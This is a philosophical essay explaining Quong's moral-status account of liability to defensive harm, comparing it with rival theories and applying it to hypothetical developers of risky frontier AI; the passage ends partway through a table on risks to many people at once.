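# The moral-status account of liability to defensive harm, applied to people who build risky AI

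## What liability to defensive harm is, and what the moral-status account says

In moral philosophy, a person is liable to defensive harm when somebody could impose that harm on her, in order to stop a threat, without wronging her. Philosophers use the concept to explain how self-defense can be permissible when injuring and killing people is normally a grave wrong, but they disagree about what a person has to do to become liable. Jonathan Quong developed the moral-status account and defends it in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020). On his view, a person becomes liable when, judged by her evidence, she acts as if someone else lacked a right that he in fact has.

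Philosophers have applied the account to drivers, householders and people standing at trolley switches. They do not appear to have applied it in print to people who build artificial intelligence (AI), though some of that work may endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Applying it to AI developers therefore means extrapolating from the philosophers' texts, and the verdict on a given developer will depend on that developer's evidence.

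### Losing a right, and having it outweighed

A claim right is a right that places a duty on someone else. If Betty has a claim right against Albert that he not stab her, he owes it to her not to do so, and he wrongs her in particular if he does. Almost everyone holds rights like this against almost everyone else, so we need to explain how a defender can permissibly hurt an attacker. In the Public Ethics Radio interview *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), Quong imagines that Albert is intent on murdering Betty for her inheritance. Most people think that Albert has forfeited his rights, meaning that he has lost a protection through his own conduct, and that Betty would not wrong him by harming him if she has to.

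Quong defines liability in his book, and *Mortal Mistakes* (Christie 2022) quotes the definition before criticizing the account. Albert is liable to a given harm imposed by Betty when he has forfeited at least one of his claim rights against her imposing it, and when imposing it is part of defending someone from a wrongful threat. Liability is therefore always to a particular harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a woman about to slap a guest who spilled tomato juice on her carpet. She may be liable to being shoved, but not to being killed with a flamethrower, even if the flamethrower is the guest's only means of defense.

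Liability also differs from desert. McMahan (2005) points out in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that if someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill her even when nobody has to die, whereas there is no such reason if she is merely liable. Quong likewise gives desert no role in justifying self-defense.

A right can also be outweighed while its holder keeps it. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Many people think she may turn it. The workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, but the five lives outweigh it. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. The right still matters when it is outweighed. It explains why the engineer must prevent much more harm than she causes, and why many people think the victims of such choices have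 a claim to compensation. This justification doesn't apply to killing Albert, which would save only one life, so the permission to kill him has to come from his lacking a right not to be killed.

McMahan distinguishes *infringing* a right, which is acting against it with a justification, from *violating* it, which is acting against it without one. He imagines a pilot in a just war who is about to bomb a military facility, knowing that the explosion will also kill innocent civilians across a neutral border. If the raid is important enough, the pilot will infringe the civilians' rights without violating them. Because neither the civilians nor the pilot have lost any rights, McMahan thinks that the civilians may shoot the pilot down and that the pilot may fire on them first. Albert, by contrast, may not fire back at Betty.

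Theorists disagree about whether a liable person has forfeited anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think that rights have built-in exceptions, so an attacker never had a right against harm in those circumstances. Others extend liability to costs, such as taxes, that people must bear without having done anything to lose a right. Quong talks of forfeiture. Nearly all of what follows requires only that the liable person lacks the right when it would have protected her.

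### What follows from liability

Quong lists four widely accepted consequences of liability, which Christie repeats. Harming a liable person does not wrong her, which makes the harm far easier to justify. She may not fight back against it. Third parties may intervene against her on behalf of someone who is not liable. She has no claim to compensation afterwards.

Whether someone is liable can affect what third parties should do. When two people threaten each other and only one is liable, a bystander knows to side with the other. Quong told Public Ethics Radio that when neither is liable, the situation is a tragic conflict between two innocent people with the same moral standing. Each may defend herself, though neither has forfeited any rights.

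The consequences of liability may not always occur together. Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, separates the loss of a right from the loss of its usual "perks", such as standing to complain and a claim to compensation. He considers people who seem to be attacking but pose no real danger, such as a bluffer with an unloaded gun. On his view, the bluffer keeps the right not to be harmed but loses the perks. If Clark is correct, showing that someone has no grounds for complaint does not show that she is liable.

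### Three senses of "permissible"

The moral-status account relies on a distinction between three ways of judging an act. Suppose a mover arrives at a house with a court order to take the owner's piano as payment for a debt. The order is an excellent forgery, and the owner owes nothing.

The mover's act is *fact-relative* impermissible, because he may not take the piano given all the facts, including those nobody could have known. But it is *evidence-relative* permissible, because he would be entitled to take the piano if the world were as his available evidence indicates. It is also *belief-relative* permissible, because he would be entitled to do so if the world were as he believes it is.

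A careless person's beliefs can differ from what his evidence supports. Suppose now that the order is genuine but names a house on another street, and the mover takes the piano from the first house he comes to without reading the order. His act is still belief-relative permissible, because he believes he is collecting a debt, but it is no longer evidence-relative permissible, because the order he was carrying showed that he had the wrong house.

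### Quong's conditions

Quong first worked the account out in a 2012 article, "Liability to Defensive Harm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the central idea to page 68 of that article, and Quong himself, in a later conference paper, refers readers to it for his conditions. The full statement is on page 38 of the 2020 book. Put in plain words, a person is liable to defensive harm for an act when two things are true:

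- Whether the act is permissible on her evidence depends on the assumption that somebody else lacks a moral right.
- That other person has the right after all, and so faces a threat, or an apparent threat, to his rights.

The first condition divides evidence-relative permissible acts into two groups. Some are permissible even when everyone's rights count at full strength. Quong thinks careful driving belongs in this group because a fair weighing of everyone's interests permits it despite the occasional death. Other acts are permissible only because the evidence gives the agent reason to think that someone has lost his standing to object, or that his claims weigh less than usual. This second group includes the mover with the forged order and a householder who attacks an innocent visitor on excellent evidence that the visitor is a killer.

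The second condition requires the assumption to be mistaken. If the order were genuine and the debt real, the mover would rely on the same assumption about the owner, but it would be true, so he would threaten no right of hers and would not be liable. Betty likewise does not become liable by shooting at Albert, because she acts as if he lacks a right against being shot, and he does lack it.

The phrase "apparent threat" covers bluffs. Christie reports a case from Quong in which Albert points a gun at Betty's head and says he will kill her. He knows the gun is unloaded and only wants to frighten her. Betty believes him and kills him. Her evidence might have been the same if he had meant it. Quong counts Albert as liable because people have a right that others not threaten them in this way, and Albert acted as if Betty had no such right.

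On Quong's account, a person can lose her own rights through a mistake about someone else's, because acting on the premise that another person lacks rights puts her out on a "moral limb". If the premise is false, somebody may have to bear a harm, and Quong thinks it more reasonable that this be the person who relied on the premise than the innocent person she endangers. *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account* (Lang 2022) calls the requirement that she treat others as if they lacked rights against harm the "as if" condition. Someone who meets it loses her own rights against harm, even if she is blameless. The mover with the forged order has done nothing blameworthy, yet if the owner bars the door and he bruises his shoulder on it, he has no complaint against her.

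Quong bases this on a general view that rights derive from what people can reasonably demand of each other, given the burdens on both sides. He thinks we can reasonably demand that other people's behavior meet certain standards, which anyone could in principle check, but we cannot demand, as a matter of right, that they have particular thoughts or intentions while meeting them.

### Evidence, belief and the word "assumption"

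Christie finds the first condition obscure. It mentions an assumption, which is most naturally read as an assumption made by the person who acts. He argues that the condition cannot work on this reading. Suppose that a mover assumes, with no evidence, that the owner has lost her right to the piano. That assumption cannot give him an evidence-relative permission. If he instead holds a convincing court order, he has the permission whatever he assumes. Christie therefore restates the condition to say that the permissibility of the act must depend on *evidence* that someone lacks a right.

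The restatement fits what Quong writes elsewhere in the book. He considers a householder whose evidence indicates that the man at the door is a murderer, but who believes for no good reason that the man has been drugged and is not responsible for his actions. Quong holds this householder liable when the visitor turns out to be harmless. He would not hold the householder liable if misleading evidence had supported the belief about the drug, because Quong thinks people may defend themselves even against attackers who have forfeited nothing. The householder has the same belief in both versions but different evidence for it.

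The account implies that a person who honestly believes that she threatens nobody's rights can still be liable if her evidence suggested that she did. It also implies that someone who acts out of hatred may escape liability if her evidence happens to support the act, which Christie thinks is a serious fault in the account.

Christie also doubts that the appeal to checkable standards favors evidence over belief. A defender often knows no more about an attacker's evidence than about his beliefs. Suppose a stranger appears to be attacking. Whether he is a malicious bluffer or an innocent man unaware of how he appears may depend on what he has heard on the news, which the defender cannot find out in time. The difficulty seems at least as great with AI developers. Their evidence may include internal test results that outsiders never see, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a particular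 developer is liable, even if they accept all of Quong's theory. Quong answered Christie and two other critics in *The Morality of Defensive Force: Replies to Christie, Hecht, and Parry* (2023).

### The account as a procedure

With Christie's amendment in place, one can apply the account in steps.

1. Check that the act threatens, or appears to threaten, a right that someone really has. If it does not, nobody is liable.
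2. Ask whether the act is permissible on the agent's evidence.
3. If it is, take away only the evidence that the victim lacks a right, leave everything else as it was, and ask whether the act would still be permissible. If it would not, the agent is liable. If it would, she is not.
4. If the act is not permissible on her evidence, ask whether it could have been permissible only if the people it endangers lacked rights against the harm. If so, she is liable.

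Step 3, called the removal test here, comes from page 93 of Quong's book, where he writes that one must hold the other facts constant and "only eliminate the evidence that supports the assumption of liability". The mover with the forged order fails this test. Without the order, he is a man carrying a stranger's piano out of her house, which he plainly may not do, so he is liable, though only to harm in proportion to the loss of a piano. By contrast, a mover is not liable if he is delivering a piano to a willing customer, takes every precaution, and loses his grip through a freak accident, so that the piano rolls toward a passer-by. The delivery was permissible because the risk was very low. None of his evidence was about anyone's lacking a right, so there is nothing to remove.

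Step 4 is less well supported. Quong's example is a reckless driver, whose speeding could be permissible only if the pedestrians in his path were liable to the harm. The mover who never read his court order looks similar, since taking the piano would have been permissible if its owner had lost her right to it. But it might also have been permissible if he had needed the piano to block a doorway against a flood that would otherwise have drowned the neighbors, and she would then have kept her right. Christie makes this kind of objection. Once Quong can change the background facts so that the victim is liable, Christie sees no principled way to rule out changes that would justify the same act on other grounds. Unless one limits which changes count, "only if" is hardly ever true. A defender of Quong has to supply that limit, and the verdict on any developer who acts against her evidence depends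 on it.

### The rival accounts

This report compares the moral-status account with three other theories of liability. Kimberly Ferzan defends the culpability account, which holds that only people who are blameworthy for a threat are liable. The mover with the forged order is therefore not liable on this account, and neither is any reasonable person who makes an honest mistake.

McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend the moral responsibility account, on which a person is liable if she is morally responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not she is blameworthy. McMahan argues that even a careful driver whose car goes out of control is liable, because she chose to drive knowing that it carried a small risk to others.

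Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account, which McMahan calls the rights-based account, is the widest. Thomson holds that anyone who will violate a person's right not to be killed unless stopped is liable, including someone who has been blown down a well by the wind and is falling helplessly onto the person at the bottom.

Quong's view falls between Ferzan's and McMahan's. He agrees with McMahan that liability requires responsibility but not blame, but he also requires the mistake about rights, so the careful driver is not liable. All four theories share the premise that a liable person must threaten to wrong somebody. *In Defense of No One* (Bowen and Goodrich 2025) rejects that premise and argues that acting impermissibly, all things considered, can be enough for liability.

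### Three developers

We can compare the philosophers' cases with three imaginary developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These developers are types, and an actual company or researcher may not fit any of them neatly.

One developer has tested her system seriously and has good evidence that it is safe, but turns out to be wrong. Another has strong warnings that her system could do great harm, and builds it anyway without giving them proper weight. A third accepts that the risk is large, but goes ahead because she has evidence that others will otherwise build something more dangerous, and she expects her project to prevent that.

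The procedure treats the three developers differently from the start. The developer who ignores warnings acts impermissibly given her evidence, so her case depends on the disputed step 4. The removal test applies to the developer with good safety evidence. Her mistake is awkward for Quong because it concerns whether her system endangers anyone, not whether anyone lacks a right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark objected in a 2026 article that mistakes about danger can also ground liability, so Quong's account is too narrow in leaving them out. The developer who hopes to prevent something worse may have a lesser-evil justification, which does not involve denying anybody's rights.

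If a developer is liable to a certain harm, then imposing it on her to stop a certain threat would not wrong her. But the harm would be permissible only if it were also necessary and proportionate. McMahan gives the example of a would-be murderer who is pulling the trigger of a gun that, unknown to him, is empty. McMahan argues that even if the man is liable, his liability would not justify killing him, because killing him would be pointless.

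## The householder who attacks an innocent visitor

Quong supports his account mainly with a case he took from McMahan, which he calls Mistaken Attacker. A man is driving through a remote area on a stormy night when his car breaks down. He is the identical twin of a notorious serial killer, and he does not know that his brother has escaped from prison and is hiding nearby. He knocks at the nearest house, hoping to use the telephone. The authorities have warned the householder, whom McMahan called Resident, that the killer will attack anyone on sight. The householder opens the door, sees what he takes to be the killer, and lunges at him with a knife.

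The twin has done nothing to lose his right against being stabbed, so Resident threatens a right the twin still has. On Resident's evidence the attack is permissible, because people may use a knife on a murderer who is about to kill them. Without the evidence that the visitor is the killer, but with the same storm, knock and stranger, the stabbing would be impermissible. Under the procedure, Resident is liable because his permission came entirely from evidence that the visitor had lost his rights.

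Quong considers Resident fully excused, because Resident believed what his evidence supported. Even so, Quong thinks that if the twin had to break Resident's arms to save himself, Resident would have no standing to complain. The culpability account cannot explain this by saying that Resident is liable, since he is not culpable, and Quong counts the case as strong evidence against that account.

### Why a blameless man should bear the cost

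Quong gives two reasons for holding Resident liable. First, treating people as if they lacked rights against harm is a grave matter, even when the mistake is honest. Everyone is normally owed equal concern and respect, and Resident acts as though his visitor were owed less. Second, Resident ought to know that his act would be wrong unless the visitor had lost his rights. Quong describes this as going out on a "moral limb", or gambling with another person's rights, and concludes that Resident should bear the loss himself.

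Otsuka used the idea of a gamble in 1994 to defend the moral responsibility account. On his version, anyone who knowingly does something dangerous gambles his own immunity from harm on its turning out well. This applies to the careful driver as much as to Resident. Quong wants to exempt the driver, so he has to distinguish gambles by what they are about, and for that he must rely on the claim that treating someone as if they had no rights is especially grave.

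Christie thinks the analogy fails even for Resident. Gambling with somebody else's money is normally blameworthy, yet Quong says we should not blame Resident. And if I bet your money and lose, the loss is yours. To conclude that Resident loses his own rights, Quong has to assume that Resident bet them, which Christie says merely restates the conclusion. Christie adds that we hold gamblers to their losses largely because they were free not to play, and someone who believes a killer is on the doorstep has no comparable freedom.

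Ferzan also argues that if Resident does nothing, he gambles with his own life. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, replies that running a risk oneself differs morally from shifting it onto someone who may be innocent. Resident chose to shift the risk, so it is fair for him to bear some of the burden. Bazargan supports this with the example of an injured walker who breaks a window to get into an empty cabin for bandages. The walker acts permissibly but still owes the owner for the window, because it would be more unfair to make the owner pay for it.

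The cabin case shows that permissible conduct can leave a person with a debt, but owing a debt is much less serious than being liable to be killed. Bazargan holds that the harm to which a person is liable increases with her responsibility for the threat. Resident attacks intentionally, so he is liable to more harm than the careful driver, but neither is liable to be killed. The twin may still kill Resident if the twin has no other way to survive, because killing someone who is already liable to serious harm is a lesser evil than letting him kill someone who is liable to none. This seems to fit the gambling idea better than full liability does, because if Resident had little real choice about gambling, that is a reason to limit his losses.

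Quong also appeals to the law, which sometimes makes people pay for damage they were not to blame for. Christie answers that such strict liability applies to activities that people can avoid with enough effort, and that they can insure against it, whereas nobody can insure against losing the right not to be stabbed.

### The Duped Soldiers

A critic could accept that the twin may fight back but deny that Resident is liable. Quong himself allows people to defend themselves against attackers who have forfeited no rights, because each of us may give our own life extra weight. Even without the moral-status account, that permission would explain why the twin may fight back. To show that mistaken attackers are liable, Quong needs a case in which the person using defensive force is not protecting himself.

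Quong imagines soldiers attacking civilians because someone has convincingly tricked them into believing that the civilians are terrorists. A peacekeeping force knows about the mistake and can stop the attack only by killing the soldiers. Quong thinks it obviously should, even if it has to kill significantly more soldiers than the civilians it saves. If nobody on either side were liable, killing ten soldiers to save five civilians would look indefensible. It makes sense if the soldiers, though blameless, have lost their rights against being killed.

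Christie objects that other features of the example may affect our judgment. Many people think that it is worse to kill civilians than soldiers, whatever either group has done, and peacekeepers usually have a mandate to protect civilians. We can remove both features by imagining that a liar has tricked ten farmers into attacking five others, and that only a passing stranger can stop them. It is much less clear that the stranger should kill the ten. Quong can still say that the stranger should, but he can no longer present this as an obvious verdict that his theory explains.

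Christie similarly worries that Resident is harder to see as blameless than Quong allows. A person who knows that a killer is nearby should lock the door. If he opens it anyway, he should have more evidence than a resemblance to the killer before he uses a knife on someone who has shown no weapon. Readers who agree that Resident is liable may be reacting to his rashness.

Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, describes a cleaner case. An extraordinarily reliable source has told a dignitary that a man named Alishan is a skilled assassin. If that is true, she can survive only by disabling him before he attacks. When Alishan comes up to shake her hand, she fires a taser at him. The source was wrong. Nothing in her conduct looks rash, yet most people still think she seriously wrongs Alishan. Christie's complaint therefore does not undermine the intuition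 that a blameless defender can wrong an innocent person. Intuitions seem to be weaker about whether the dignitary also becomes liable.

### Did the twin ever have the right?

Otsuka accepts that Resident is liable, but he argues that Quong is not entitled to say so, given Quong's view of where rights come from.

1. According to Quong, people have a right against an act only if they can reasonably demand that others refrain from it.
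2. Quong uses this principle to exempt the careful driver. Her driving carries so little risk that nobody can reasonably demand that she stay at home, so she contravenes no one's rights by setting out.
3. It is just as unreasonable to demand that Resident refrain. On his evidence, he would be waiting for a murderer to kill him.
4. The twin therefore never had a right against attack by someone in Resident's position.
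5. If the twin had no such right, Resident did not threaten it, and Quong's second condition for liability is not met.

Otsuka adds that the risk is small in both cases. Very few innocent people will ever look to a conscientious householder exactly like a killer about to strike. If the tiny risk of driving means that it contravenes no one's rights, the same should be true of careful self-defense.

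Otsuka had presented an earlier version of this argument at a conference in 2018, and Quong responds to it on pages 162 to 166 of the book. Quong separates the question of whether people in general have a right against a certain type of act from the question of whether a particular person has waived, transferred or forfeited a right that people generally have. For the first question, it makes sense to ask what we can reasonably demand. Nobody can reasonably demand that strangers on a busy street speak no louder than a whisper, so there is no right to a silent street. The second question depends on what the person has actually done, whatever anyone's evidence suggests, because people need effective control over their own rights. The twin only knocked on a door, so he still has the ordinary right not to be stabbed.

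Otsuka replies that this control is what makes the right so burdensome to others. If the twin cannot lose the right by innocently looking like a killer, respecting it leaves Resident defenseless against an apparent killer. That is a reason not to recognize such a broad right in the first place. Otsuka also doubts that we ultimately care about control over our rights. We want control over our lives, and having fewer rights reduces that control, just as being able to lose them by accident does.

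Much depends on how one describes the act. People obviously have a right against being stabbed, but it is less obvious that they have a right against being stabbed by someone with overwhelming evidence that they are about to kill him. Quong describes the driver's act narrowly, as careful driving rather than running people over, so he needs a reason to describe Resident's act more broadly. He might say that the narrow description of Resident's act already includes the visitor's supposed loss of rights, and that questions about losing rights belong under the other heading. But that reply relies on the division Otsuka is challenging.

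Quong (2024) lists a twenty-page reply to Otsuka and three other critics, published in *Criminal Law and Philosophy* in 2022. The book leaves room for a defense that questions the third step. The twin's right does not require Resident to stand still, since Resident's attack remains permissible on his evidence. In practice, the right means that if Resident turns out to be wrong, which will happen rarely, he may be harmed and have no complaint. That is a much lighter burden than waiting to be murdered, and the twin might reasonably ask him to accept it. But Quong ties rights to demands that others *refrain*, and this defense would have him also tie them to who should bear the burden of mistakes, which is a real change to the theory.

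If Otsuka is right, and if Quong keeps the rest of his theory, the twin and Resident are in a tragic conflict between two innocent people, and a bystander has no reason based on liability to side with the twin. The Duped Soldiers would not be liable either, so the peacekeepers would lose their license to kill the larger group. On Bowen and Goodrich's view, Resident could still be liable because stabbing the twin is impermissible all things considered, even if the twin has no right against it. But accepting their view would mean giving up the moral-status account.

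Lang also thinks that Quong cannot maintain the line between Resident and the careful driver, and he calls the "as if" condition "morally undermotivated". Quong's variation with the misleading evidence about a drug helps show why someone might agree. The twin is just as innocent and just as close to death, yet Resident is no longer liable. It is hard to see why the twin's protection should depend on the kind of false evidence Resident had. Lang thinks philosophers should take more minimal accounts of liability seriously. In earlier work, Lang (2017) argued that the permission to defend oneself comes mainly from the defender's *not* being liable. On that approach, the twin may resist because he has done nothing to make himself a proper target, and we need not find a special feature of Resident's reasoning.

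### Mistakes that the victim could not have prevented

Quong and Otsuka both assume that we can settle what is reasonable by looking at Resident and the twin. Renée Jørgensen, who published the paper on the dignitary under the name Bolinger, disagrees. She compares Alishan with a man who follows a woman down an alley at night and rushes at her, meaning only to scare her, and whom the woman then tasers. Both women have good evidence and both are mistaken, yet most people think that only Alishan has grounds to complain. So a well-supported belief cannot be what makes a mistake reasonable, in the sense that it wrongs nobody.

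Her explanation begins with how risk is distributed across a community. Defenders who use force quickly make themselves safer by exposing other people to mistaken attacks, while those who hesitate out of respect for others' rights run more risk themselves. Mistaken attacks also fall most heavily on groups that defenders already distrust. In one of her cases, a Black man hurries out of the rain into a motel lobby and reaches for his wallet, and a woman at the cash machine mistakes it for a gun.

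Bolinger argues that fairness requires a shared norm under which certain kinds of behavior count as signals of aggression. Defenders must usually be able to tell whether the norm permits them to act, and well-meaning people must be able to predict what would make them look dangerous, so that they can avoid it. Someone who gives such a signal anyway cannot complain about a proportionate response. The man in the alley gave one, but Alishan did not, because he could not have known what an informant had said about him.

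The twin is in Alishan's position. He could not have foreseen that his face would make him look like a killer, so on this approach he keeps his right. This gives Quong's side a better answer to Otsuka than the appeal to control does. A rule that let people lose their protection through evidence they cannot predict or avoid would distribute harm unfairly, even if it benefited Resident. It does not follow that Resident is liable, because Bolinger is explaining when a mistaken defender wrongs someone, and her explanation does not require the "as if" condition.

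Jørgensen (2025), in *Rewriting Rights*, extends the approach to uncertainty about consent as well as attack. We often cannot be sure whether somebody has changed what we may do to him, which she calls "normative opacity." In an abstract published by the American Council of Learned Societies, she argues that it is unjust to decide which mistakes are reasonable by evaluating individuals separately, and that we should instead ask which norms best coordinate everyone who is trying to avoid both making mistakes and suffering from them.

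### Which AI developer resembles Resident?

An AI developer resembles Resident if her work endangers people and is permissible on her evidence only because that evidence indicates that they lack a right against the danger. Few developers are in that position. A company that releases a powerful model usually believes that the model is safe enough or that the benefits are worth the risk. Either belief might be badly wrong, but neither includes an assumption about forfeited rights that the removal test could remove. A developer who cites dangerous rivals may believe that those rivals have forfeited a right, but she needs some other justification for the risk her own system poses to bystanders, who have forfeited nothing.

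The closest matches involve consent, since people can waive rights as well as forfeit them. Suppose a developer wants to test an AI agent that breaks into computer networks, and an excellent forgery convinces her that a hospital has agreed to be the target. The test will disable equipment that patients need. Without the evidence of consent, she is simply attacking a hospital, so she fails the removal test as Resident does. She is blameless, but on Quong's account she would still have no complaint if the hospital's engineers wrecked her test servers to stop the agent. A team that uses an AI system to select military targets, relying on convincing but false intelligence that the targets are fighters, would resemble the Duped Soldiers.

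This would be hard to extend to the general public. A developer might argue that people have consented through their government, because a regulator licensed her system. But if the license made the risk permissible only by waiving everyone's rights, and a regulator cannot waive them, she would be relying on a false premise, much as Resident does. More often, a license would matter as evidence that the system is safe, or as part of a fair procedure for deciding which risks to allow. Jørgensen's approach supports a claim of general consent even less. People who have never heard of a system have not signaled that they accept its dangers, and they could not have known that they needed to refuse.

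A developer who did make Resident's kind of mistake would find it harder than Resident to escape liability through Otsuka's objection, because its third step depends on how much a person would lose by refraining. On his evidence, Resident would be dead within moments. The developer with the forged authorization could telephone the hospital, and someone deciding whether to train a more capable model can usually wait, run more tests or build something else. Delay may lose her money and her lead over competitors, and it may deprive other people of a useful medicine, but demanding that she hold back is far easier to justify than demanding that a man let a murderer kill him. The people she endangers therefore have a stronger claim to keep their rights than the twin has, even by the standard Otsuka uses against Quong.

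The developer may have a stronger defense in the part of Quong's argument about low risk. Quong exempts the careful driver, even though she could easily skip the cinema, because her driving is so unlikely to hurt anyone. The developer can use that defense only if her evidence indicates that the risk is very small.

The gambling rationale fits most developers better than it fits Resident. Christie objected that a defender cannot reasonably avoid the gamble, but a developer generally can. However, a developer gambles that her system is safe, not that anyone lacks rights, so on Quong's account the gamble alone does not make her liable. On McMahan's and Otsuka's accounts, it may make her liable if her system turns out to threaten innocent people.

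## The careful driver, and whether building AI is a practice like driving

Quong and McMahan reach opposite verdicts about the driver in a case called Conscientious Driver. A woman who keeps her car in good repair and always drives alertly is on her way to the cinema when a freak accident sends the car veering toward a pedestrian. The car will kill him unless he destroys it with a grenade, which would kill her.

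McMahan invented the case, and he thinks Driver is liable to be killed. Nobody could blame her, but she chose to drive for her own purposes, knowing that there was a tiny risk of losing control. McMahan claims that someone who chooses a risky activity is responsible for what happens if the risk comes about. He doesn't claim that only Driver could have avoided the harm, since Pedestrian could have stayed at home. He admits that this is a comparatively slight difference between the two, and it settles who should die only because they cannot share the harm. If Pedestrian could save himself by injuring Driver and accepting a minor injury of his own, he might have to do that instead of killing her.

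According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar objects that Pedestrian is also partly responsible if he could foresee that walking by a road might put him in a car's path. Lazar asks why Driver should then bear all the harm, when the two could toss a coin. This is a much weaker defense of AI developers, because people can keep away from roads, with some inconvenience, but cannot avoid a system that could do damage worldwide. If McMahan is right about Driver, a developer who knew of a small risk that their system would kill people, and whose system is now about to do so, has an even weaker claim to be spared.

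Quong thinks Driver is not liable, because Pedestrian has no right that other people refrain from careful driving. When she sets out, she does not treat him as if he lacked a right that he has. The removal test gives the same result, since none of her evidence was about anyone having lost a right. Quong still thinks Pedestrian may throw the grenade, because people may give their own lives extra weight. For the same reason, he thinks Driver may kill Pedestrian to stop him. McMahan would disagree that she may do this, since he thinks she is liable.

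In *If One Can't Lose Such a Right in These Circumstances*, Otsuka (2022) agrees with McMahan about Driver. He adds that she could not complain if Pedestrian needed only to break her arm to survive. A broken arm is so much less serious than a death that a lesser-evil justification would cover it, whether or not she was liable. This undercuts one of Quong's arguments about Resident, the householder who attacks the innocent twin. Quong noted that Resident could not complain about broken arms, but the same is true of Driver, whom Quong considers not liable.

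### When a risky practice is permissible

Quong's verdict on Driver depends on his view that careful driving is a permissible practice even though it sometimes kills people. He gives three reasons for thinking so:

- The risk does not fall disproportionately on some groups.
- The harm is incidental, meaning that it is a side effect of driving and neither its aim nor its means.
- The risk is acceptable given the benefits that everyone derives from the practice.

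The last of these does not require everyone to drive. People without cars get lifts from friends, ride buses, buy goods that arrive by truck, and live in economies that depend on roads. Quong thinks people benefit roughly equally, at least in industrialized societies.

Quong does not discuss AI, but we can apply the same test to frontier AI development. If it passed, the public would have no right that careful developers stop, and a careful developer would not be liable if her system went out of control.

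The risk from AI can look more evenly distributed than the risk from driving. Pedestrians and cyclists have less protection in a crash than the people inside the car. If an AI system killed everybody, it would kill its developers and their children too. Smaller disasters would probably spread the harm less evenly. A large cyberattack would do most harm where hospitals and power companies have weak defenses and few people to repair the damage. The balance of risk and benefit also varies with age. A seriously ill person of eighty may have a lot to gain from faster medical research and few years to lose, while the reverse is true of a healthy child. So a developer might meet this condition for the worst outcome and fail it for others that are more likely.

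Most of the risk from AI also seems to be incidental. A developer who loses control of a system did not want that to happen, and her project would have gone just as well if nobody had been in danger. Helen Frowe, one of Quong's main critics, contrasts incidental risks with Russian roulette, where the danger is the point, and with Resident's knife, which is his means of saving himself. Some AI projects are closer to these two cases. A government uses risk as a means if it builds an unpredictable weapon so that its rivals will fear it. So does a company that releases an undertested model to learn from whatever goes wrong, because even if it hopes nobody gets hurt, it needs to expose people to the model to find out. Quong's defense of driving does not cover such projects.

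The condition about shared benefits is the hardest for developers to meet. In their favor, frontier models already help people in many occupations, and someone who never uses one may still take a medicine that scientists found with its help, just as people without cars eat food delivered by truck. A developer can reasonably say that a useful general technology tends to benefit people who played no part in it.

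But the risk reaches some people much more reliably than the benefits do. Quong claimed roughly equal benefits only for industrialized societies, and a worldwide AI disaster would also harm people outside them. A subsistence farmer with no internet connection cannot use the models. He might eventually gain from cheaper medicines or better crops, but he would bear the full risk of a catastrophe from the start. Most of the profits would go to the owners and staff of a few companies.

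The benefits that count are the additional ones a new model would bring, because people could keep using existing models if developers stopped training more capable ones. Many of these benefits are only predicted. Someone who expects the next models to cure common cancers will think more risk is justified than someone who expects slightly better office software. Since Quong judges permissibility by the agent's evidence, a developer would need good evidence that the risk is very low and that the additional benefits are real and widely shared.

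### The light switch and the cost of holding back

Quong's defense of driving relies on a broader theory of rights, in which a person's right against harm depends on what she can reasonably demand of others rather than on what will in fact happen. He and Frowe debated this view in *The morality of defensive harm*, a pair of papers for the Aristotelian Society.

Quong supports this view in his book with a case called Day's End. A man flips a light switch at home, not knowing that this will cause an explosion that badly burns his neighbor. He cannot tell this flip from the harmless ones, so to comply with a duty not to cause such harm, he would have to never turn on a light. Any particular flip is very unlikely to hurt someone. Quong concludes that the neighbor cannot reasonably demand that the man give up electric light, and so has no right that he leave the switch alone. Frowe replies that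 we can deal with some of Quong's problem cases by narrowing the scope of the right not to be harmed, without making the right depend on anyone's evidence.

A developer would struggle to use the light-switch argument, whether or not she can tell dangerous training runs from safe ones. (A training run is the long computation that produces a new model.) If tests can show which runs are dangerous, people need only demand that she run the tests and stop when the results are bad. If no test can, then avoiding the dangerous runs means avoiding all frontier training. That would be a real sacrifice, but unlike living in the dark, it would let most people carry on as before, because very few people train frontier models. The argument helps the developer only if her evidence indicates that the risk is about as small as the risk from a light switch, and she would hardly need the argument then.

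Quong's full principle, which he calls the Revised Harm Thesis, has more parts. Whether one person can demand that another refrain from a harmful act depends on many considerations, including:

1. how important the activity is
2. how costly it would be for the agent to refrain
3. whether the agent had enough opportunity to avoid facing the choice
4. whether the potential victim had enough opportunity to avoid being in danger.

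Developers' strongest argument is that their work is important. An activity that might speed up most of science is more important than an evening at the cinema, though a particular training run may not be important just because AI is. Refraining would also be a substantial burden, since a company that pauses may lose customers, staff and investors. But these losses are mostly commercial, and people routinely demand that companies accept such losses for the sake of safety. A bank, for example, usually may not endanger bystanders to protect its market share. The heavier burden falls on patients, who would have to wait longer for treatments if the new models would really have produced them.

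The other two considerations favor the public. Founders and senior researchers chose this work and could do something else, although a junior engineer who needs a visa or a salary has less freedom. Most of the people in danger had no choice, whereas Pedestrian could have taken a different street.

None of this is conclusive. Frowe points out that playing frisbee in a park also does badly on Quong's list. It isn't very important, players could easily give it up, and other people would have to stay out of parks to be completely safe. But almost everyone thinks we may play frisbee. Quong says that his list is incomplete, so he can look for another consideration that explains why. A developer could hope that the same consideration would make her work permissible too, but she cannot infer this from the frisbee case, because we are confident that frisbee is permissible before we consult any theory,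 and there is no such agreement about building frontier AI.

### Eight billion pedestrians

Quong asks what one person can reasonably demand of another. AI development may endanger everyone at once, and developers do it repeatedly, so we need to know whether his test can take account of scale and repetition.

Suppose a trip to the cinema has a 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) chance of killing Pedestrian, which is the figure Frowe uses. The table compares this trip with two acts that impose the same risk on each of the world's 8.2 billion people. "Expected deaths" means the number of people at risk multiplied by each person's chance of dying.

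| Act | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Chance that anybody dies |
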